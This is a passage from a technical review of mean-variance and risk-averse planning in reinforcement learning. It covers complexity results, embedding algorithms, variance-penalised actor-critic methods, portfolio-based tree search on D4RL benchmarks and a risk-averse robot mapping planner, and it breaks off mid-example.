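where u is a concave utility function that never decreases. Setting u(x) = −(1/α)max(−x, 0) gives CVaR. A quadratic utility that stays flat after its peak gives the monotone mean-variance criterion, although Wang and colleagues label it mean-variance. *On the computation of optimal monotone mean variance portfolios* (2012) had already linked this utility to monotone mean-variance portfolios.

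Their algorithm estimates a model from the dataset and plans backwards, with the remaining budget b as part of the state. It subtracts a penalty from the value of each action that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the data. For K recorded trajectories of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about

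H²L√(C|S|/K),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a small error from rounding b. Here |S| is the number of states, C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do, and L is the steepest slope of u. Since the error shrinks with √K, the data needed for the same guarantee grow with L². The table compares several objectives for a task of 100 steps.

| Objective | L | Value of L | Data needed, relative to expected return |
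|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 1/α | 20 | 400 |
| Monotone mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 1 + λH | 11 | 121 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.1 | e^(λH) | 22,026 | About 485 million |

These figures come from worst-case guarantees, so a real task may need far less data. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any offline method, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. For CVaR, however, that limit is zero unless α is close to 1, because the proof relies on a hard problem with a rare success, which CVaR ignores. A better method might therefore learn a CVaR policy from much less data than the table suggests.

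## Computing a mean-variance plan

Bellman's principle fails for variance, so a planner cannot maximise the mean-variance objective simply by improving each decision separately, and probably no general method for maximising it is nearly as fast as those for maximising expected return.

### Why the problem is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any policy has at least a given expected return and at most a given variance. If a fast method could decide this in every case, it would also lead to fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows only as a power of the length of the problem's description.

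The proof starts from SUBSET SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Computer scientists already knew this problem to be hard. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the matching planning problem begins with a coin flip. After tails, the task ends with a return of 0. After heads, the planner passes through four states, one for each number, and in each state it chooses to gain or lose that many points.

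Suppose the variance has to be zero. Tails always gives 0, so heads must always give 0 too, which means the planner's gains must equal its losses. It can gain 3 and 8 and lose 5 and 6. If the last number were 10 instead of 8, no choice would work, because the numbers would add up to 24 and no group of them adds up to 12. The closest the planner could get to 0 after heads is 2, which gives a variance of 1. A policy with zero variance exists exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, so a fast test for such policies would also solve SUBSET SUM.

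The theorem is about bounds on the mean and variance, but the same construction shows that planning with a variance penalty is no easier. If heads leads to a total of x, the return has a mean of x/2 and a variance of x²/4, so the plan scores x/2 − λx²/8, which is highest at x = 2/λ. With λ = 0.2, the best total is 10, which the planner can reach by losing 6 and gaining the other three numbers. With λ = 0.25, the best total would be 8, which no combination gives. Deciding whether a list of numbers can reach a chosen total is as hard as deciding whether the list can be split evenly.

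These problems are hard only when the numbers are large. If each of 50 numbers can be a gain or a loss, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. But if no number exceeds 100, the running total always lies between −5,000 and 5,000, so the planner can use a table with at most 10,001 totals for each state. With 15-digit numbers, the table could have more entries than there are combinations.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use such tables in *pseudopolynomial* algorithms, whose running time depends on the size of the rewards and not just on how many digits they have. The unknowns in the linear program are the probabilities of being in each state with each reward total and taking each action. Both E[W] and E[W²] are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming can determine whether any policy has a given mean and a variance within a given limit.

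Finding the highest mean within a variance limit is harder, because the variance also contains the square of E[W]. They approximate the solution by dividing the possible means into narrow strips and finding the smallest E[W²] in each. They leave open whether an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm exists. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the planner can round them down to multiples of a small amount δ, which lowers the return by at most Tδ over T steps.

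A mean-variance planner may need to remember its reward so far, and doing so also makes its plan easier to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is hard for planners that see only the current state and the time, even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. In their construction, the planner receives 1 or −1, moves to one of several states and has to cancel that reward there. A planner with memory can take the opposite reward, but one without memory has to choose a single reward for each state that cancels whatever came before. Finding choices that all fit together amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle.

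### Guessing the mean

Variance is awkward to plan for because it depends on the mean, which in turn depends on the whole plan. One way around this is to guess the mean first. For any number y,

E[(W − y)²] = Var(W) + (E[W] − y)².

The variance is therefore the smallest value of E[(W − y)²], which occurs at y = E[W]. Substituting this minimum into the objective gives

max over policies of { E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W) } = max over y of max over policies of E[W − (λ/2)(W − y)²].

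For a fixed y, the inner problem contains no squared expectation. It is an ordinary planning problem with a quadratic utility function, and the planner can solve it backwards if its state includes the reward so far. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, store this information as the amount z that remains after subtracting the rewards so far from y. The best value from state s at time t is then

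V_t(s, z) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a)V_{t+1}(s′, z − r(s, a)) },

where the sum runs over possible next states, and the value after the last step is −(λ/2)z².

In the earlier example of the refused reward, a coin flip gives 10 or 0, and the planner can then take or refuse a further 1. With λ = 0.4 and a guess of y = 5.5, a final return of W is worth W − 0.2(W − 5.5)².

| | Takes the point | Refuses the point |
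|---|---|---|
| After a win | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| After a loss | −3.05 | −6.05 |

The planner refuses the point after a win and takes it after a loss, which gives an average value of 1.45. This plan's mean is 5.5, which matches the guess, so 1.45 is also its true mean-variance score.

To be sure this is the best plan, the planner also has to consider other guesses. Any y between −2 and 8 leads to the same plan. Above 8, the planner always takes the point, which gives a true score of 1, and below −2 it never does, which gives a true score of 0. The planner therefore only needs to try one guess from each range. Xia and Yu prove that the number of such ranges is always finite when the task has finitely many states and actions.

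A planner that does not know the ranges can try evenly spaced guesses. Suppose the best plan has a score of S and the nearest guess differs from that plan's mean by ε. The plan's value in the inner problem is then S − (λ/2)ε², so the plan selected for that guess must have a true score at least that high. With λ = 0.4 and guesses spaced 1 apart, ε is at most 0.5, and the selected plan's score is at most 0.05 below S. For a task of 100 steps with whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, this takes 2,001 guesses, and each requires solving a planning problem with up to 2,001 reward totals in every state.

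### The solution for portfolios

Li and Ng (2000) used the same idea much earlier to solve the portfolio problem. *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection* derives formulas for the best policy and the efficient frontier of an investor who trades over several periods. Its *embedding* method replaces the mean-variance problem with a family of quadratic problems, then finds the one whose solution also solves the original. Gao and colleagues use a version in which the auxiliary problem contains a number b and matches the original when b equals expected final wealth, so b has the same role as y.

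Portfolios are easier than most planning problems because an investor's wealth already includes all past gains and losses, so the state needs no extra memory. Xia and Yu show that their method gives the same policy as Li and Ng's. If R is the growth of the safe asset over the whole period and x is the starting wealth, the best guess and the best score are

- y = Rx + (1 − C)/(λC)
- score = Rx + (1 − C)/(2λC)

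Here C is a number between 0 and 1 that decreases as the opportunities in risky assets improve or the number of periods increases.

In an example that Xia and Yu take from Li and Ng, an investor with wealth 1 trades three risky assets over four periods, with an interest rate of 4% and λ = 4. The formulas give an expected final wealth of about 10.1 and a score of about 5.66. The investor must start by borrowing heavily and holding risky assets worth more than 26 times their wealth. Few real investors could do this, and limits on borrowing or on betting against stocks make the problem harder to solve by formula.

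Later methods handle such limits numerically. *A parsimonious neural network approach to solve portfolio optimization problems* (2023) trains a network to choose the portfolio and maximises the mean-variance objective directly, without working backwards. It uses the embedding result to check the network's answer for an investor with several constraints and a ten-year horizon. The result is a committed plan, which the investor may later want to abandon. *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) uses the fixed-target problem to develop a learning algorithm for an investor who cannot bet against stocks and has no model of their returns. The algorithm explores by randomising its investments, and the paper chooses the amount of randomness so that the solution stays closely related to the one without exploration.

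### Local optima

Trying thousands of guesses is slow, so Xia and Yu propose a faster method. The planner starts with any policy, sets y to that policy's mean, and solves the inner problem to get a new policy. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. The score never falls, because the new policy scores at least as high as the old one for the current y, and setting y to the new policy's mean cannot lower that score.

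In the coin example, an initial guess of y = 9 leads the planner to always take the point. That plan has a mean of 6, so the planner tries y = 6 next and finds the plan of refusing the point after a win. This plan has a mean of 5.5, so the planner tries y = 5.5, finds the same plan again and stops.

The method can also stop at the wrong plan. Suppose the planner can choose a certain return of 5 or a gamble with a mean of 10 and a variance of 20. With λ = 0.4, the gamble scores 6 and the certain return scores 5. But if the planner starts at y = 5, the gamble scores only 6 − 0.2 × 5² = 1 in the inner problem, while the certain return still scores 5, so the planner keeps the certain return. Any starting guess below 7 leads to the same plan.

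Xia and Yu prove that their method finds the best policy if states and actions vary continuously over convex ranges and affect rewards and later states linearly. Portfolios without trading limits satisfy this condition, but a delivery robot choosing between two routes does not, because its actions don't vary continuously.

The method was tested on three problems. It found the best policy from all five starting guesses in Li and Ng's portfolio example, and from every starting guess in a queueing problem where a server is penalized both for working faster and for leaving work unfinished. The third problem was managing a warehouse with room for ten items over ten periods. With an initial stock of four items or fewer, all five starting guesses led to the best policy. With more stock, some led to other policies with scores close to the best.

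*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives a method that always finds the best policy. The paper applies it to the long-run variance of single rewards, which leaves out the covariances between steps, but the argument also works for the total return if the state includes the reward so far.

If the inner problem at y selects a plan with mean m, any plan whose mean is closer to y must have a lower true score than the selected plan, because it had a smaller penalty for missing the guess and still was not selected. The planner can therefore discard every mean closer to y than m, and make its next guess in the middle of a range that remains. In the example with the gamble, the possible means lie between 5 and 10, so the first guess is 7.5. The inner problem selects the gamble, whose mean is 2.5 away from the guess. No other plan has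 a mean further away, so the planner can stop after one guess.

A second rule speeds up the search. Since variance is never negative, a plan's score cannot exceed its mean, so the planner can ignore any plan whose mean is below the best score it has already found.

In the worst case, this search must solve 2N + 1 inner problems for a task with N policies, and N is usually enormous. Xia and Ma found it much faster in practice. For a warehouse with room for four items, which has 120 policies, the search solved only six inner problems, compared with a worst case of 241. It found a policy with a mean-variance score of −4.500. An older method that finds only local optima sometimes stopped at scores of −5.376 or −6.382, which are 19% and 42% worse. Larger warehouses and heavier variance penalties produced more local optima, so the small losses in Xia and Yu's warehouse test may not be typical.

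Xia considers a special case that requires no search over y, in which all the policies being compared have the same expected return from any given state. In Sobel's recursion, later choices could complicate the variance only through the spread in expected returns, and those returns are now fixed. Minimising variance therefore becomes an ordinary planning problem with a discount factor of γ² and a different reward. The shared expected return need not be the highest possible, so a designer can accept a lower return for less variance, and repeat the calculation for different returns to trace an efficient frontier. However, the designer has to specify an expected return for every state, and some choices match no policy.

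### Learning from sampled trajectories

The methods above mostly need a known model and a problem small enough to solve in a table. *Policy-gradient* methods instead run a policy, observe the returns and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the objective. For variance, this direction is

∇Var(W) = ∇E[W²] − 2E[W]∇E[W],

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The last term causes difficulty because it multiplies two expectations, and a planner cannot estimate their product without bias by using the same trajectory for both.

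Estimating a product of expectations by multiplying two estimates from the same sample can give a biased result. For example, if a fair coin's payoff W is 10 or 0, then E[W] × E[W] = 25. Squaring the result of a single flip gives 100 or 0, which averages 50. Multiplying the results of two independent flips gives 100 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 25. A policy-gradient method can avoid the same bias by using one trajectory to estimate E[W] and another, independent trajectory to estimate ∇E[W].

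The alternative is to keep a running estimate of E[W] and update it much faster than the policy, so that the estimate settles before the policy changes noticeably. This is known as using *two time scales*. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to work by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor that began in 2012, and describes it as the basis of most later methods. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh extended it to discounted tasks in 2013 and proved that their algorithms converge.

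The running estimate serves the same purpose as y. Once y is fixed, the objective E[W − (λ/2)(W − y)²] is a single expectation, so one trajectory is enough to estimate its gradient. In 2018, Xie and colleagues based a learning algorithm on this idea, which alternates between updating y and updating the policy.

In 2021, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson applied the alternation to single rewards in a method called *mean-variance policy iteration*. It replaces each reward r with

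r − (λ/2)(r − y)²,

where y is the average reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then improve the policy, after which the method recomputes y and repeats. The planner does not need to remember its reward so far, but the penalty ignores covariances between steps, as reward volatility does. Xia and Ma also point out that gradient-based methods of this kind converge slowly and can get stuck in local optima.

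### A penalty at every step

An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Many methods that penalise variance train a second critic to estimate it. Panda and colleagues drop the second critic and use the spread in the value estimates instead. One version, random scaling, tracks how much each estimate has fluctuated around its running average during training. The other, bootstrapping, keeps ten extra sets of estimates, updates each on a random half of the data, and measures how much they differ.

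Their stated objective is E[W] − β Var(W), so β corresponds to λ/2. However, their algorithm does not maximise this objective. It moves each value estimate towards

R + γ[Q(s′, a′) − βσ̂(s′, a′)],

averaged over the policy's next actions a′, where R is the reward and σ̂ is the estimated spread. Because Q(s′, a′) already contains the penalties for later steps, the critic subtracts a new penalty at every step of the trajectory.

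If σ̂ were the true variance of the remaining return, this would count the same risk repeatedly. Suppose a plan's only uncertain reward comes after its tenth action. Without discounting, the remaining return has the same variance at each of the ten actions, so the plan incurs the penalty ten times. If the uncertain reward came after the first action, the plan would incur the penalty only once, even though the mean-variance objective gives both plans the same penalty.

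But σ̂ measures how unsettled the value estimates are, which depends partly on random rewards and partly on the learning process, so it is not the variance of the return. The convergence proof requires only that σ̂ stays below a fixed limit, and treats it as a fixed penalty at key steps, so it would work equally well for a penalty unrelated to variance. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the policies their method converges to generally differ from those the true variance would produce, and that the difference disappears only as β approaches zero.

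The method may still be useful for reducing variance. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and some cells give random rewards with the same average as the reward from ordinary cells. With random scaling, setting β to 0.1 lowered the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed roughly the same. In a continuous version of the task, both forms of the method reduced the variance by 40% to 50%, comparable to the reduction from a method with a second critic.

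The other test was a simulation of a factory that makes superconducting wire, based on 58,240 sensor readings. The agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage to keep the wire's quality high and consistent. Panda and colleagues added random noise that increased near the limits of the heater's range and after sudden adjustments. The last two columns of the table show how well each policy does on the stated objective, calculated from the means and standard deviations they reported for random scaling.

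| β used in training | Mean return | Standard deviation | Score at this β | Best score of the five policies at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 58.84 | 58.84 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 57.92 | 58.79 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 56.53 | 58.38 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 56.39 | 56.39 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 40.73 | 50.68 |

Panda and colleagues highlight the policy trained with β = 0.01, which cut the standard deviation by 63%. But the policy trained with no penalty scores higher on the objective with that β, because a penalty of 0.01 is too small to justify the loss in mean return. At β = 1, the trained policy scores about ten points less than the one trained with β = 0.1. Its standard deviation is also higher, whereas a planner that maximised the objective would never choose a higher variance when the penalty is larger.

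β therefore does not measure how much mean return a designer would give up for each unit reduction in variance. Panda and colleagues try different values and look for the one that reduces spread the most without lowering the mean return by more than 5%. They tune β separately for each version of the method because the two estimates of spread are on different scales.

The two versions also respond to different kinds of uncertainty. In the factory test, bootstrapping reduced the standard deviation by 44% at β = 0.1 but increased it from 4.48 to 5.55 at β = 0.01. Panda and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, where almost all the variation came from chance. Bootstrapping measures disagreement between estimates trained on different halves of the data, which mainly reflects a lack of data, so they expect it to be more useful when data are scarce or the model is uncertain.

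## Two planners built on portfolio theory

Elbaz and colleagues apply Markowitz's portfolio problem directly to planning. Their planner, Wall Street Tree Search (WSTS), uses the portfolio weights to decide which candidate trajectories to explore further. *Risk Aversion in Belief-space Planning under Measurement Acquisition Uncertainty* (Chaves, Walls and colleagues, 2015) uses another idea from portfolio theory. The robot chooses one path, as a risk-averse investor might choose one gamble, and avoids paths that could leave it too unsure of its position.

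### A model that generates trajectories

WSTS makes its predictions with the *Trajectory Transformer*, which Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on recorded trajectories. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Janner and colleagues turned trajectories into tokens by dividing the range of every number in a state, action or reward into intervals and giving each interval a token. For a robot with 11 sensor readings and 3 motors, each time step takes 16 tokens: 11 for the state, 3 for the action, 1 for the reward and 1 for the *reward-to-go*, the discounted total of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording.

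The trained model can extend a trajectory one token at a time. It generates the actions as well as their results, so its trajectories tend to resemble recorded ones. Janner and colleagues argue that this makes model exploitation less likely than when a planner can try any action in the model.

There are too many possible trajectories to check every one, so the planner uses *beam search*. It extends a small set of partial trajectories by one step in several ways, keeps the best results, and repeats until it reaches the planning horizon. Janner and colleagues' version keeps the trajectories with the highest predicted rewards, including the reward-to-go at the end. The robot then takes the first action of the best trajectory and replans.

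### Dividing the search among candidates

WSTS uses the same trained model but has a different rule for keeping trajectories. At each step of the search, it

1. extends the current trajectories to produce a set of candidates;
2. calculates a mean and a variance for the return of each candidate;
3. solves a portfolio problem to give each candidate a weight;
4. draws a fixed number of candidates at random, with the weights as probabilities, and continues from those.

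The planner can draw the same candidate more than once, which concentrates the search on it. After the last step, the search returns a single trajectory. The robot takes the first action of that trajectory and replans, as before.

The means and variances come from the model's predictions. The model gives a probability to every possible value of a reward, and these probabilities determine the reward's mean E[r] and variance Var[r]. For a candidate of T steps, where R is the reward-to-go, Elbaz and colleagues calculate

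- mean = Σγ^t E[r_t] + γ^T E[R_T]
- variance = Σγ^(−2t) Var[r_t] + γ^(−2T) Var[R_T]

with both sums running from t = 1 to T − 1. The negative exponents make later variances larger, because the model's errors tend to grow as it looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the planner multiplies the mean of a reward ten steps ahead by 0.90 and its variance by 1.22. The variance of an ordinary discounted reward at that step would have a factor of 0.82, so the formula adds a deliberate safety margin.

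The planner then chooses the weights w that maximise

w′μ − (δ/2)w′Σw,

where δ is the risk-aversion coefficient λ. The matrix Σ has the candidates' variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The weights serve as probabilities, so they cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose there are three candidates, with means of 10, 9 and 6 and variances of 8, 2 and 1. At the best allocation, μ_i − δσ_i²w_i has the same value for every candidate with a positive weight, and no other candidate has a higher mean than this value. For δ = 1, the first two candidates satisfy

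10 − 8w₁ = 9 − 2w₂,

which gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.7. Both sides equal 7.6, which is more than the third candidate's mean of 6, so that candidate gets nothing.

| Candidate | Mean | Variance | Weight at δ = 0.1 | Weight at δ = 1 | Weight at δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

A nearly risk-neutral planner puts all its search effort into the candidate with the highest mean, while a more cautious one spreads its effort across candidates. As δ grows without limit, the weights become inversely proportional to the variances, so even a very cautious planner still gives the first candidate, the riskiest, about 8% of its effort.

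### Results from 2022

Elbaz and colleagues tested WSTS on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They used nine of the datasets, which cover three simulated robots learning to move. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, and Hopper has one. For each robot, the "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-replay" data include everything recorded while training that policy, and the "medium-expert" data mix the partly trained policy's trajectories with an expert's. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

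The table gives means and standard errors over 15 runs. WSTS used the same trained networks and search settings as the original planner.

| Data | Robot | Ordinary beam search | WSTS | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 41.9 ± 2.5 | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 94.2 ± 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 82.6 ± 6.9 | 86.1 ± 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 46.9 ± 0.4 | 47.6 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |
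| Medium | Hopper | 61.1 ± 3.6 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 79.0 ± 2.8 | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 94.4 ± 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 110.0 ± 2.7 | 111.0 ± 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 101.9 ± 6.8 | 107.0 ± 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 78.9 | 81.6 | |

For Hopper on medium data, Elbaz and colleagues list a beam search score of 67.4, which Janner and colleagues obtained with a different way of dividing numbers into tokens. The beam search average of 78.9 instead uses 61.1, which comes from the same version as the other eight scores. With 67.4, the average would be 79.6, and WSTS would lead by 2.0 points instead of 2.7.

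The improvement in the average score may be due to luck. If the runs are independent, none of the nine differences exceeds two standard errors, and neither does the difference between the averages. The evidence that WSTS is more stable is stronger. Its scores varied less across runs on seven of the nine datasets, all except Hopper on medium data and HalfCheetah on medium-expert data. Some of the reductions were large, such as for Walker2d on medium-expert data, where the standard deviation fell from about 26 points to 6.

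Elbaz and colleagues also varied δ for Walker2d on medium-replay data. Lower values allowed higher scores but increased the risk of failure, as the mean-variance trade-off predicts. However, the researchers did not test a planner that searches equally widely without using the predicted variances, so it is unclear how much of the stability comes from penalising variance.

### What the portfolio controls

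The robot follows only one trajectory at a time, and choosing it at random does not spread risk as holding a mixture does. In the three-candidate example, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a variance of 1.7 under the portfolio objective, but executing one of the two candidates at random with those probabilities would give a variance of 4.0. The portfolio therefore diversifies the search effort, and the risk of the executed plan depends on how the planner makes its final choice.

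The published algorithm returns the "max" of the last set of candidates without defining what it maximises. If it maximises expected return, the penalty on variance may have little effect on the final choice. For example, if the three candidates reach the last step with δ = 4 and the planner draws ten times, the first has an 83% chance of surviving. If it survives, the planner executes it because it has the highest mean. The mean-variance objective, applied to each candidate separately, would rank it last, with a score of −6 against 5 for the second and 4 for the third.

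Spreading the search can still help, because a trajectory that looks best now may look worse after a few more steps. But when a search ends by choosing the best candidate, it can also make sense to favour uncertain ones. Suppose one candidate is worth 10 for certain and another will turn out to be worth 13 or 5 with equal probability. The second has a lower mean, but a planner that explores both and then picks the better one gets 11.5 on average. This works only if further search reveals the second candidate's value. Extending a trajectory inside the model cannot reveal that the model is wrong, so caution makes more sense for the model errors that concern Elbaz and colleagues.

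The diagonal matrix handles the same errors poorly. If the model overestimates one way of running, every candidate that runs that way shares the mistake, but the portfolio problem treats those candidates as independent. The variance formula also omits the covariances between steps, so it underestimates the effect of an error that persists through a whole trajectory.

### What the predicted variance measures

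Elbaz and colleagues use the variance of the model's predictions as a sign that a trajectory has reached unfamiliar states. However, the variance of a single predicted distribution combines randomness in the environment with uncertainty about the model, and a network can also make wrong predictions with low variance in unfamiliar states. Their evidence that the predictions are well calibrated comes from a study of language models, and they suggest that better uncertainty estimates might improve their results.

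The reward-to-go adds a third source of variance. It depends on the policies that produced the data, and medium-replay data come from policies at many stages of training. Suppose half the recordings that pass through a state come from a weak policy that went on to earn 20, and half come from a skilled one that went on to earn 100. The predicted reward-to-go then has a variance of 1,600, even if the environment is deterministic and the model is perfect. The planner will choose its own actions from that state, so this variance is not a risk to it.

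The predicted variance can also miss real risks. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that leads to a reward of 10 or −10 and one that leads to 6 or 4, with equal chances in each case. The Trajectory Transformer generates states as well as actions, so its beam search finds and selects the trajectory in which the riskier action happens to earn 10, even though that action's expected return is 0.

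WSTS would probably make the same mistake. Once the search has generated the lucky state, the model predicts a reward of 10 with almost no variance, so a variance penalty would barely lower the plan's score. Villaflor and colleagues instead train separate models for the agent's behaviour and the world's response, and choose the behaviour with the best predicted worst case. They note that D4RL is mostly deterministic, so good scores there do not show that a planner can handle chance.

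### Choosing the risk-aversion coefficient

In the test, δ ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. Elbaz and colleagues used higher values for medium-replay data and lower ones for medium-expert data, reasoning that a planner can trust larger datasets from better policies. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it changes the meaning of the coefficient. In Markowitz's formula, poor data should increase the estimated variance, while λ expresses how much the investor dislikes a given variance. If δ has to rise when the data get worse, it is probably compensating for variance estimates that are too low.

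Setting δ separately for each dataset also makes the scores harder to interpret, because offline learning is supposed to work without trials in the environment. Elbaz and colleagues acknowledge that tuning usually requires such trials and suggest using data quality as a guide instead, but data quality does not determine an exact value. On medium data, δ was 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the three robots. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes unreported trials as a wider problem in the field and cites work showing that each algorithm's performance depends on how many trials its developers use for tuning.

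Elbaz and colleagues also acknowledge the usual objection to variance. They write that they "need not penalize the risk of high returns" and hope to use better portfolio methods.

### Accounting for similar candidates

*Portfolio Beam Search* (Elbaz and Salzman, 2025) addresses some of these problems but keeps variance as the measure of risk. Its planner fills in the off-diagonal entries of Σ. It measures the similarity of two candidates as the share of their parts that match, then multiplies this by both of their standard deviations to get their covariance.

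For example, three candidates could have equal means and variances. The first two match in 90% of their parts, and the third has nothing in common with either. WSTS would give each a weight of one third, so the two near-duplicates would together get 67% of the search. If the weights also account for similarity, the near-duplicates together get 51% and the third candidate gets 49%.

Similarity is only a rough guide to shared errors. Two trajectories may have no parts in common and still depend on the same false prediction, such as how well a foot grips the ground. They may also share many steps that the model predicts accurately and differ only in the uncertain ones, so they have few errors in common.

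The new planner also includes a term, with coefficient α, meant to stop the weights from concentrating on a few candidates. The printed formula adds α times the sum of squared weights, which would reward concentration, so the sign is probably wrong.

Elbaz and Salzman used δ = 1 for eight of the nine datasets, which partly answers the objection about tuning. Their formula has no factor of one half, so this corresponds to λ = 2. Their planner averaged 82.4 over 30 evaluations per dataset, versus 78.9 for the original planner, and the average standard deviation fell from 12.7 to 4.4. If the runs are independent, the gain in the average is about 2.6 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than the 2022 test provided.

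The exception was HalfCheetah on medium-expert data. Elbaz and Salzman lowered δ and α to 0.01 there, but the new planner still scored 92.4 with a standard deviation of 9.5, while ordinary beam search scored 95.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Ordinary beam search was already reliable on this dataset, so a portfolio had little risk to reduce.

### How the scores compare now

Other methods have since scored much higher on these datasets. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods, including its own, NEUBAY. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer trajectory planner and reports scores for the six datasets without expert data. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores.

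| Method | All nine datasets | Six without expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer with beam search | 78.9 | 67.2 |
| Wall Street Tree Search | 81.6 | 70.3 |
| Portfolio Beam Search | 82.4 | 71.3 |
| Shortcut Trajectory Planning | – | 76.5 |
| NEUBAY | 96.2 | 86.9 |
| VIPO | 100.8 | 94.3 |

VIPO, another model-based method, has the highest average in Ni and colleagues' comparison. It scores 80.0 on medium data for HalfCheetah, compared with 47.6 for WSTS. These gaps are much larger than the 2.7 points WSTS gained by changing the search, but they are not evidence against portfolio methods themselves, because the newer methods also differ in their models and training. The newer scores depend on tuning too, since Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, which they describe as common practice.

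*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but D4RL's datasets depend on software that nobody maintains any more. The paper regenerates D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks and creates new locomotion datasets with stronger expert policies, so a score of 100 on the new datasets means a higher return than on the old ones. The new datasets may not separate methods well, however. On Hopper, six algorithms, including plain imitation, all average between 94.5 and 96.1.

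### A robot that may miss its measurements

Chaves and colleagues consider a robot that maps its surroundings while tracking its own position. Its uncertainty grows as it moves and shrinks when it recognises a place it has seen before. One of their examples is an underwater robot that inspects a ship's hull with a camera. Much of the hull looks the same, so the robot may return to an earlier place and fail to match the new images to the old ones.

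Some earlier planners averaged over possible failures and predicted a single final uncertainty for each path. Chaves and colleagues instead treat every measurement as a separate success or failure with its own probability, so the final uncertainty is random. They define the robot's "wealth" as

W = T − (total variance of the final position estimate),

where T is the most uncertainty the designer will accept. The robot then maximises the expected value of the power utility function

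U(W) = W^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η sets its risk aversion. The Pratt–Arrow measure for this function is η/W, so the approximate certainty equivalent of a path is

E[W] − (η/(2E[W]))Var(W).

This is the mean-variance objective with λ = η/E[W]. Unlike a planner with a fixed λ, the robot becomes more cautious as its expected uncertainty approaches the limit. Chaves and colleagues chose power utility because neither exponential nor quadratic utility behaves this way.

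In the underwater simulation, with η = 4 and T = 0.05, the robot twice had to choose between two paths. Path A offered more informative matches, but each was less likely to succeed. The certainty equivalents below are calculated from the published means and variances and leave out the small penalty for distance.

| | First decision, path A | First decision, path B | Second decision, path A | Second decision, path B |
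|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a match | 23% | 80% | 28% | 89% |
| Predicted final uncertainty | 0.0293 | 0.0305 | 0.0446 | 0.0450 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00099 | 0.00006 | 0.00155 | 0.00006 |
| Certainty equivalent of W | 0.0206 | 0.0195 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |

A previous planner that ignored this risk chose path A both times. The risk-averse planner chose A at the first decision and B at the second, when the robot was closer to its limit. In 1,000 simulated runs, the robot exceeded the limit on path A twice at the first decision and 147 times at the second. The risk-averse planner therefore avoided A when it had become much riskier, but took 1.7 to 2.6 times as long to evaluate a path.

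But the predictions behind the second decision were too optimistic. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with a mean of 0.0446 and a standard deviation of 0.00155 can exceed 0.05 at most 7.7% of the time, whatever its distribution. Path A exceeded it 14.7% of the time, so the predicted mean, the predicted variance or both must have been too low.

One likely cause is the way Chaves and colleagues approximate the mean. A simpler example of theirs shows the effect. A sensor starts with one unit of information about its position, and the variance of its position estimate is 1 divided by its information. The sensor has a 20% chance of receiving a strong measurement at one location, while at another it always receives a measurement with a tenth as much information.

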